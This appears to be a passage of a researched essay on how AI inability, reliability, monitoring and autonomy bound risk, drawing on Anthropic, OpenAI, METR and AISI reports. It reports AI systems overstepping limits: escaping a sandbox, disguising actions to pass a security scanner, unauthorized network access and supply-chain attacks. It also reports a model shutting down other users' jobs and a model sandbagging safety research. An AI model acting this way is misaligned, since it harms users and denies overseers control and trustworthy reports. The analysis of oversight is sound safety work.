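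Anthropic responds to the worry about unwritten reasoning with a narrower claim, that a model can't build on a thought step by step unless the thought appears in the text. On this view, hidden reasoning is possible but has to be shallow, which should make complicated plans hard to carry out in secret. Anthropic doesn't assume that a model writes down everything that influences it, and it cites studies in which models left out important and unflattering information. It also accepts that some harmful behaviour, such as subtly doing poor work, may not need much reasoning.

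Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would have had to hide its misalignment consistently in real work as well as in tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence that the model didn't behave well merely because it knew it was being tested, although Anthropic hadn't shown that the technique would reliably expose a model that did.

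Scores on the main concealment tests also improved by plausible amounts from one model to the next. To fake this, Mythos Preview would have had to aim for scores slightly better than its predecessors'. This argument against faking is less persuasive for the two tests on which it did worse than Opus 4.6, a result Anthropic found surprising.

Real work is probably the best of these answers, because a model can't safely treat it as a test. But it addresses only behaviour that ordinary work would bring out. A model that misbehaves only in a rare situation that hasn't come up yet doesn't have to hide anything, so its inability to keep secrets offers no protection.

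### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of alignment risk stayed at "very low" for most of the summer. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a mistaken rating of "low" in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic again rated the risk very low and said the model's covert capabilities didn't reduce the company's confidence.

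The August report raised the rating to "low". It covers the period up to 15 July and includes Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily inside the company but didn't plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic now organises its case into eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), a guide to the report, calls it the most important. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it has seen, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that nobody would prevent.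 The claim about covert capabilities supports the estimates of several of these factors.

Anthropic thinks widespread unknown misalignment is very unlikely, partly because it saw none in earlier models. It also expects to limit most reversible harm because a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, some of them would be visible to a monitor, and detecting one would be enough to trigger a response. Both arguments assume that the model isn't good at hiding. The guide sums up the pattern as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence".

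According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment of covert capabilities may be wrong, and that many of its other claims would fail if it were. thezvi thinks the claim that these capabilities are limited is probably true for now but will become less so. But thezvi rejects Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment it didn't know about, because such misalignment would already have escaped every check, and there would be little reason to expect the same checks to contain it.

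A lack of reported problems can also mean that nobody looked properly. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The models didn't need any special skill at concealment for the problem to go unnoticed. In the formula above, $q$ therefore depends on the developer's attention as well as the model's ability, so testing the model can measure only part of it.

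On thezvi's reading, Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain, though the claims by themselves would have supported "very low" for the routes to harm that the report covers. The higher rating doesn't mean that Anthropic found a new dangerous ability. One reason for the uncertainty, according to the guide, is that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic was less confident that training wouldn't accidentally produce severe, widespread misalignment. Axios also quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in an assessment of Model 2, because Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

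### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI uses capability levels to decide which safeguards a model needs, and "Critical" is above "High". The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published in February 2026, says that model was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next major model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. On 1 September, about seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

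In both February and August, OpenAI acted before it had established that the model was that capable. This approach requires a developer with unclear evidence to treat the model as dangerous. Anthropic adopted a similar approach when it promised sabotage reports for all models beyond Opus 4.5. Once OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level, it could no longer argue that the model was safe to release because it was bad at hacking. OpenAI needed to restrict who could use the model's hacking abilities and to make the public version refuse advanced hacking requests.

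In September OpenAI also called for safety cases built on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to produce restraint, and the other two are safeguards, so none of them requires the model to be weak in general. But Anthropic's reports show that these measures still depend on the model being unable to do specific things. Developers have to check alignment training with tests the model can't fool, containment works only if the model can't find a way out, and monitoring works only if it can't act unseen. OpenAI's proposed safety cases would therefore still need evidence about covert capability, even for a model that everyone agrees is capable of serious harm.

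## How does greater capability turn failed attempts into successful ones?

An AI agent would have to complete many steps to break into a company's network or keep a hidden copy of itself running, and a mistake at one step can waste all the work before it. An agent can therefore be good at each step of a harmful action and still almost never complete the whole action. These failures protect people, but a modest improvement in the agent's reliability can remove most of that protection.

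Suppose that an action has $n$ steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and that a single mistake is fatal. If the steps are independent, the whole action succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 90% of its steps right succeeds at a 32-step task 3% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. Even the difference between 90% and 98% is easy to miss when watching a single step.

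Real agents can recover from some mistakes. An agent that gets 90% of steps right on the first try and then repairs half of its errors does as well as one that gets 95% right and repairs none. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, and found newer models markedly better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it.

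### Ord's half-life

Steps are awkward to count, because one person's single step is another person's ten. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoided the problem by measuring a task by how long a person would need for it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

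$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. $T$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. For an agent with a 5-hour horizon, a 20-hour task amounts to four 5-hour tasks in a row, each with an even chance of failure, so it succeeds 6% of the time. With a 16-hour horizon it succeeds 42% of the time.

When an agent's horizon doubles, its new success rate on a given action is the square root of the old one. If horizons double every four months, a 20-hour action that succeeds about 6% of the time will succeed 25% of the time after four months and 50% after eight. Before that, there may be a long period in which the agent almost never succeeds, even though its horizon is growing just as fast. An agent with a 75-minute horizon would complete the same action about once in 65,000 attempts, and after one doubling still only once in 256.

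Ord's formula can be tested because it also predicts how much an agent's horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task will complete three in a row about half the time, so its 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the measurements were. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, so the ratio was always lower than predicted.

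A reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) changed Ord's mind. Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, $k$, which lets the failure rate change with the length of the task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is Ord's original formula. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Every AI model Hamilton examined had a $k$ below 1, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord put the typical value at about 0.6. He concluded that agents do worse than his original formula predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

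The consequences for harmful actions are mixed. The table applies both curves to a 20-hour task, using time horizons METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | 50% time horizon (confidence interval) | Success on a 20-hour task, constant failure rate | Success on a 20-hour task, $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
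| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes (32 to 106) | 1 in a million | 1.5% |
| o3 | 121 minutes (74 to 201) | 0.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | 7% | 22% |

Developers released the last four of these models in 2025. On Ord's original curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, the first model of that year had no realistic chance of completing a 20-hour task. On the other curve, it would already have succeeded about once in 65 tries, so models were never as incapable as the original curve suggests, and their chances of success rose more gradually.

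The figures in the last two columns are extrapolations, and the fourfold to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured is consistent with any $k$ from about 0.6 to 0.8. Ord also warns that a third curve, METR's, fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives very different estimates for very short and very long tasks. Their estimates of the task length that a model completes 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

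### Harder tasks or a falling failure rate?

A $k$ below 1 could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. An agent halfway through a break-in would then be more likely to finish than its average success rate suggests, and interrupting it early would be especially valuable. It could also mean that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. An agent soon fails the hard ones, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones, and its average success rate falls more slowly than its success rate on any typical task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

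*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curves can't distinguish the two explanations, however much data METR collects. Running the same task more than once can help. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if every run has an independent 50% chance of success, but half the time if the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

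METR's results lie between these extremes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

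After allowing for this, Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested that the rate rises. The newer data gave a similar result overall, but no leading model showed a clear rise on tasks that people had actually timed. Zhao's method relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. Differences between tasks are still the more likely explanation, because METR's unanimous runs show them directly.

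A 6% success rate on break-ins may not be the agent's chance of breaking into any particular network. The agent might have a 6% chance against every network, or it might get into 6 networks out of 100 nearly every time and never into the other 94, in which case its limited capability does not protect those 6.

### How far the time horizon can be trusted

The calculations depend on the time horizon $T$ and how fast it grows. In METR's January data, it doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a statistical error that had affected the individual horizons.

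In November, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's summary that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR knows least about the longest tasks. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Human times in the November version are also mostly estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Most of the disputed figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are in that range.

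Successive doublings of the time horizon may also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models and found that difficulty doesn't rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. A jump from 4 to 15 minutes, nearly two doublings, may be a small improvement. So even if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a particular harmful action may not come within reach on schedule. Models could take a long time to get past a range where difficulty rises sharply, or one modest improvement could carry them through several doublings.

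### Repeated attempts

An agent that fails may be able to try again. How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices the failure.

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real agent. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $q$. If it fails, someone catches the agent with probability $d$ and stops it for good. Otherwise the agent tries again with the same chances. The probability $P$ that it succeeds before capture satisfies

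$$P = q + (1-q)(1-d)P$$

because the agent either succeeds now, or fails unnoticed and is back where it started. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)d}$$

Ord's formula gives an agent with a 5-hour horizon a 6% chance of success per attempt at a 20-hour task. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, and overseers catch half of its failures, it succeeds 11% of the time. After its horizon doubles twice, to 20 hours, it has a 50% chance per attempt and succeeds 67% of the time against the same overseers. The weaker agent could also reach 56% without any improvement if overseers caught only 5% of its failures, because it would get about nine attempts on average instead of about two.

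Inability and detection support each other here. An agent's weakness gives overseers many failures to notice, and their attention prevents the agent from making up for weakness with persistence. Rewriting the formula in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) shows the exchange rate:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{d}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Catching a tenth as many failures is as bad as multiplying the agent's odds on each attempt by ten.

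Detecting failed attempts can't fully compensate for an agent's growing ability to succeed. Even if overseers catch every failure ($d = 1$), the agent still succeeds on its first attempt with probability $q$. Once $q$ reaches 50%, the risk stays at or above 50% however well overseers catch failures. Developers then need safeguards that block a successful action while it is under way or reverse the damage afterwards.

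Combining this formula with the two success curves shows how weak an agent would have to be for its limited capability to keep the risk acceptable. Suppose a developer will accept a 10% chance that an agent attempting a 20-hour harmful action completes it before capture. The table gives the longest 50% time horizon the agent can have without exceeding that chance.

| Share of failures that overseers catch | Constant failure rate | $k = 0.6$ |
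|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 5% | 2.7 hours | 42 minutes |

In this example, not knowing which curve is right matters more than a tenfold difference in detection. If the agent's horizon is 4 hours and the action takes 20 hours, a developer might think the safety margin is wide. If detection catches half of the failures, that is correct on the first curve and wrong on the second.

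Because METR's repeated runs tend to have the same outcome, the formula overstates how much an agent gains by retrying the same target. An agent that must get into one particular system may fail on the tenth attempt for the same reason it failed on the first. The formula is more accurate for an agent that can move to a new target each time.

It leaves out learning, which helps the agent. An agent that finds out why it failed should have a higher $q$ on its next attempt. Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview relied on monitoring partly for this reason.

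### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a measurement that can be compared with the first formula. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on a simulated network. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

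If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent would have to get 96.3% of steps right to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. So the error rate per step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%. Ten runs are too few to be sure of this, since an agent that finishes 3 of them could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The 32 steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, an agent that averaged 16 steps should have finished about one run in five, yet no model had finished before Mythos Preview. Most likely Opus 4.6 could do many of the steps but kept getting stuck at a few difficult ones. An average of 16 steps therefore doesn't show how close a model is to finishing regularly, because it may lack only one skill or several.

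The improvement from 3 to 6 came without a new model release, and AISI pointed out that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model. A developer who finds that an early version usually fails can't assume that a later version released under the same name will usually fail too.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. In the notation above, AISI measured $q$ with $d$ at zero. A real company might notice the agent at step 5, and AISI did not test whether the agent could avoid detection.

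Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concludes that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks autonomously. AISI's testing doesn't establish this, because it didn't include a hardened network. Better evidence has to come from defended systems, including the real ones that agents reached during 2026.

### Copying themselves and attacking without permission

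AISI has also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. An escape would require several of these skills in the same attempt, so the success rate on separate tests is not the chance of escaping. If an escape took five stages, each as hard as the tests, a model that passed 5% of the tests would escape in about 3 of every 10 million attempts, and one that passed 60% would escape in about 8% of attempts. The second model would still fail most of the time, but it would probably escape eventually if it could keep trying without anyone noticing.

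In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Supply-chain attacks reach a victim through software or services it relies on. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested before release and without OpenAI's filters for hacking requests.

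The increase could reflect greater capability, greater willingness, or both, because an agent has to attempt an attack before it can complete one. Each model's completion rate is $P(A)\times P(C \mid A)$, the probability that it attempts the attack times the probability that it completes an attempt. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about a fifth of its attempts and Astra completed nearly all of them, so the whole difference is skill. If both completed 65% of their attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol made an attempt in about 10% of runs and Astra in about 45%, so the difference comes entirely from willingness to attempt the attack.

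The two cases call for different responses, because further training might reduce a lack of restraint, while the developer may want to keep hacking skill for legitimate customers. To tell the two apart, testers would have to count failed attempts and also ask each model to carry out the same attack with permission.

### Incoherent failures

The calculations so far assume that an agent keeps pursuing the same goal until it succeeds or someone stops it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a reason to doubt this. They asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes don't serve any goal.

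Hägele and colleagues measured how inconsistent models' errors are by giving models the same task repeatedly. They divided the errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. A model that always makes the same wrong choice has only bias, while one that goes wrong differently each time has mostly variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance the model's error-incoherence.

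In one study, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model the researchers measured. The effect of making models larger varied between experiments, so the researchers think scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

An agent that wanders off course after a few hours won't complete a long covert plan, such as hiding a copy of itself for weeks, even if it is skilled enough to carry out each step. This fits METR's observation that agents were much better engineers than strategists. But wandering off course doesn't prevent damage that takes only one step, such as deleting a database by mistake.

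Incoherence may make repeated attempts more dangerous, because an agent whose mistakes vary may avoid them on the next run, unlike one that makes the same mistake every time. Whether incoherence is protective then depends on whether overseers catch the failed runs.

The finding also concerns the runs that fail. As models improve, they can fail less often while their remaining failures stay just as incoherent. Mythos Preview's 4 failed runs out of 10 may have been incoherent, but that would not have protected the network's owner in the 6 that succeeded.

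### Success on real work

Tests with automatic scoring may overstate what agents can do elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle in "messier" settings, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to look for information. A defended network is likely to present both difficulties.

The best data on real work come from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

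These figures are another check on Ord's original formula, under which doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For the longer tasks in October, the formula predicts a success rate of 21% (46% squared), but the actual rate was 35%. For March it predicts 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. So on real work too, agents did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Researchers' choices could also explain the good results on long tasks, if they delegate a long task only when it looks easy.

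Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data refute the popular forecasts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 times higher than his figure for Google and 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI.

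Part of that gap comes from how human time is measured. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. The right measure depends on the harm. METR's times may be a fair guide for an agent that breaks into an unfamiliar network, because it competes with outsiders. But an agent that sabotages its developer's research has to fool people who know the project well.

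Naam also argues that agents are improving much more slowly on real work than the forecasts assume. Whether OpenAI's success rates support this again depends on the shape of the curve. If the failure rate is constant, the rise from March to October means that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven and a half months, roughly half as fast as on METR's tasks. If $k = 0.6$, it doubled about every four and a half months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks.

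Low reliability limits an agent's usefulness more than the harm it can do. The OpenAI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person a few minutes, but they still complete about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A company won't rely on an agent that fails two times out of three, but an attacker can if the failures go unnoticed.

Judgment remains AI models' clearest weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the article adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly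 below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how quickly that weakness will disappear.

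## How does greater autonomy shrink the margin?

The inability margin can shrink even if a model's skills stay the same, because it also depends on what people let the model do. An agent that can't break into a server in ten minutes may manage it if people let it run for ten hours, and it doesn't need to break in if they have already given it the password.

### The same model with more freedom

A short run protects people because the agent has to stop before trying many approaches. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting round a restriction on each try, and each try takes ten minutes. If the tries are independent, it gets through 11% of the time in a one-hour run (6 tries) and 95% of the time in a 24-hour run (144 tries). METR's repeated runs suggest that real tries are far from independent, so the true gain would be smaller. Long runs can also weaken restraint. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment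 in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

A model with wider permissions can cause harm without much skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation on a shared server. The model shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It apparently didn't have to break into anything, because it already had access to other people's jobs.

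Even rare failures become likely when enough copies run. If one run in 100,000 ends in serious harm, a company that makes 1,000 runs a year will probably never see a case, while one that makes ten million can expect about 100 a year. Copies can also influence each other. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report in which a model held back effort on a safety research task, and the behaviour spread to other agents through a shared notebook. The automated scoring system did not flag this. People found the problem by reading the logs, and only because the agents had written down their reasons for refusing.

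A person who approves each of an agent's commands has a chance to stop a harmful one before it takes effect. If the person sees only the finished work, all the harm may come before anyone notices, in which case $\theta$ is 1. Balesni and colleagues point out that a few consecutive actions might be enough for a catastrophe, for example if an agent copies out the weights of a dangerous model. Checking only a sample of the agent's work could easily miss those actions.

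### Why people trust better models with more

A company gives an unreliable agent short jobs because someone has to check everything it produces. If the agent gets half its jobs wrong, the reviewer finds mistakes often and has good reason to keep looking. If a better agent gets 2% wrong, the reviewer reads about 50 jobs for each mistake, and reviewing starts to look like a waste of time. The reviewer comes to trust the agent because of its ordinary work, which is weak evidence about whether it will take rare harmful actions.

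Anthropic's staff likewise found Mythos Preview unusually reliable and came to use it widely, often with broader permissions and less human contact than they had given earlier models. Review can also delay work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company. A company with that bottleneck has to slow its agents down, review less of their work, or let other AI systems do the reviewing.

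*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (ypyl, 2026) summarises a study of millions of interactions with Anthropic's agents. The time Claude Code worked on its own nearly doubled in three months. Experienced users gave it more autonomy but also monitored it actively, so trusting an agent more doesn't have to mean neglecting oversight. Claude Code also often limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification.

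Most of the actions in the study were low-risk. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface. A few agents already work in healthcare and finance, where mistakes can be harder to reverse than in code.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin, but also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and can be led to more remote and dangerous places, which can add more risk than the guide's care removes.

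Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier in the same way:

- It can cause greater harm when it acts on a bad goal or misunderstands a request.
- It often uses methods that an average user finds harder to follow, so casual oversight becomes less effective.
- It is useful with more autonomy and more powerful tools, which gives people a reason to watch it less closely.

The comparison fits the last of these best. On an easy path, a seasoned guide is safer than a novice, and the clients are in more danger only if they go somewhere harder. Keeping capable models on easy jobs would not fully solve the problem, because a model that is better at hacking can do more damage on an easy job too, and its user may still struggle to follow what it is doing. A guide also differs from a model in sharing the clients' danger, which gives the guide a personal reason to turn back.

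The comparison also leaves out accidents like Antigravity's deletion of a user's drive, which a more capable model might have avoided. If most harm comes from such accidents, greater capability may reduce total harm.

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents when its staff used Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of the model caused nearly all of them, although those versions were still less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own explanation, which supports the argument, is that incidents increased mainly because the model was used more widely. To separate the effect of exposure from the effect of skill, an outsider would need to know how many hours each model had worked and with what permissions.

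### When better behaviour means more harm

The argument is easier to test if the earlier formula for the probability of harm is multiplied by the number of runs, $N$. With $a$ for the share of runs that include an attempt and $s$ for the share of attempts that succeed despite the safeguards, the expected number of harmful successes is

$$H = N \times a \times s$$

The numbers in the table are invented. The newer model attempts harm a tenth as often as the older one.

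| Case | Runs | Attempts | Success per attempt | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Newer model | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 60 |
| Newer model, no growth in use | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 3 |
| Newer model, better safeguards | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 2 |
| Newer model, no growth in use and better safeguards | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1 |

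In this example, neither limiting use nor improving the safeguards alone brings harm below the older model's level. Doing both reduces it tenfold, because the newer model's better behaviour is then the only change.

Better behaviour alone could also be enough, but runs grow by a factor of 20 and success by a factor of 30, so attempts would have to become more than 600 times rarer, occurring in less than one run in 6 million. Such an improvement would be difficult to confirm. Even if a model attempts harm once in 100,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only a 1% chance of including an attempt.

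The total also depends on how much damage each success does. With backups, 60 successes could do less damage than one did before. A model might also behave best where the stakes are highest, and some evidence suggests Mythos Preview did. Anthropic says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings but hasn't shown the severe misbehaviour of its predecessors.

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model tried to get past network restrictions and reach the internet in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. A million episodes would contain about 500 attempts and 100 successes. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the connection only to complete its task, so these successes don't count as harmful in the formula. But they show that a success rate of about one in five is realistic for at least some restrictions.

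### How much autonomy agents have now

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how its own agents work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

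Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5. The scale measures how much direction people give an agent, not how much access it has. An agent could lead a project inside a sealed test environment, or work under close direction with the power to delete a company's database.

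About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Some of these blocks may have been false alarms, and the figure leaves out any harmful actions the monitor allowed, so it doesn't measure how often agents attempted harm.

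A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Balesni and colleagues warned in 2024 that it could be too expensive for trusted people to review every action, and Anthropic's figures show how much work that would take. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing a billion decisions would take about 17,000 people working full time for a month.

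METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's data and staff, found in November that people remained in control of the research. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can't easily check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

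### How agents get their permissions

Software usually controls an agent's permissions one action at a time. It blocks forbidden actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. Claude Code also has an automatic mode that blocks some actions without waiting for the user.

Developers also decide when a new model can start working on their own systems. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as a version did well enough in tests during training. Mythos Preview had improved so much that the company added a 24-hour check before allowing it. Staff ran about a dozen assessments, found no coherent misaligned goals, and approved the model for internal use.

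The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later use. Anthropic says it hadn't tested the model enough on long runs, and that the 24-hour timeframe had led staff to look for blatant failures. The model also did less varied work during the check than afterwards, because access was restricted. Developers can reduce this problem by widening access gradually, but then some of the testing happens when the model can already do damage.

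### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar case involving an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had given the model a public contest in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

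The model was working in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had failed to find such weaknesses and given up on that part of the task. This comes close to answering the second counterfactual test, since a more capable model got past a safeguard that had stopped weaker ones.

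The harm was small, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Although the company closed the submission quickly, other participants had already seen the new training method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and said openly that it wanted to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. Checking one action at a time is therefore a poor safeguard for a model that works for days.

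OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It then built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop. It did nothing because it timed out, so its low severity was partly luck.

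OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but several weeks of limited use is a short trial for a problem that standard tests had missed.

### Taking autonomy back

Developers can withdraw a model's access in a day, unlike its skills. OpenAI did so with its long-running model. It later paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Pausing training also limits autonomy, because agents use tools and can reach real systems while they are learning. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public, and it urged the partners who received it not to use it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse damage.

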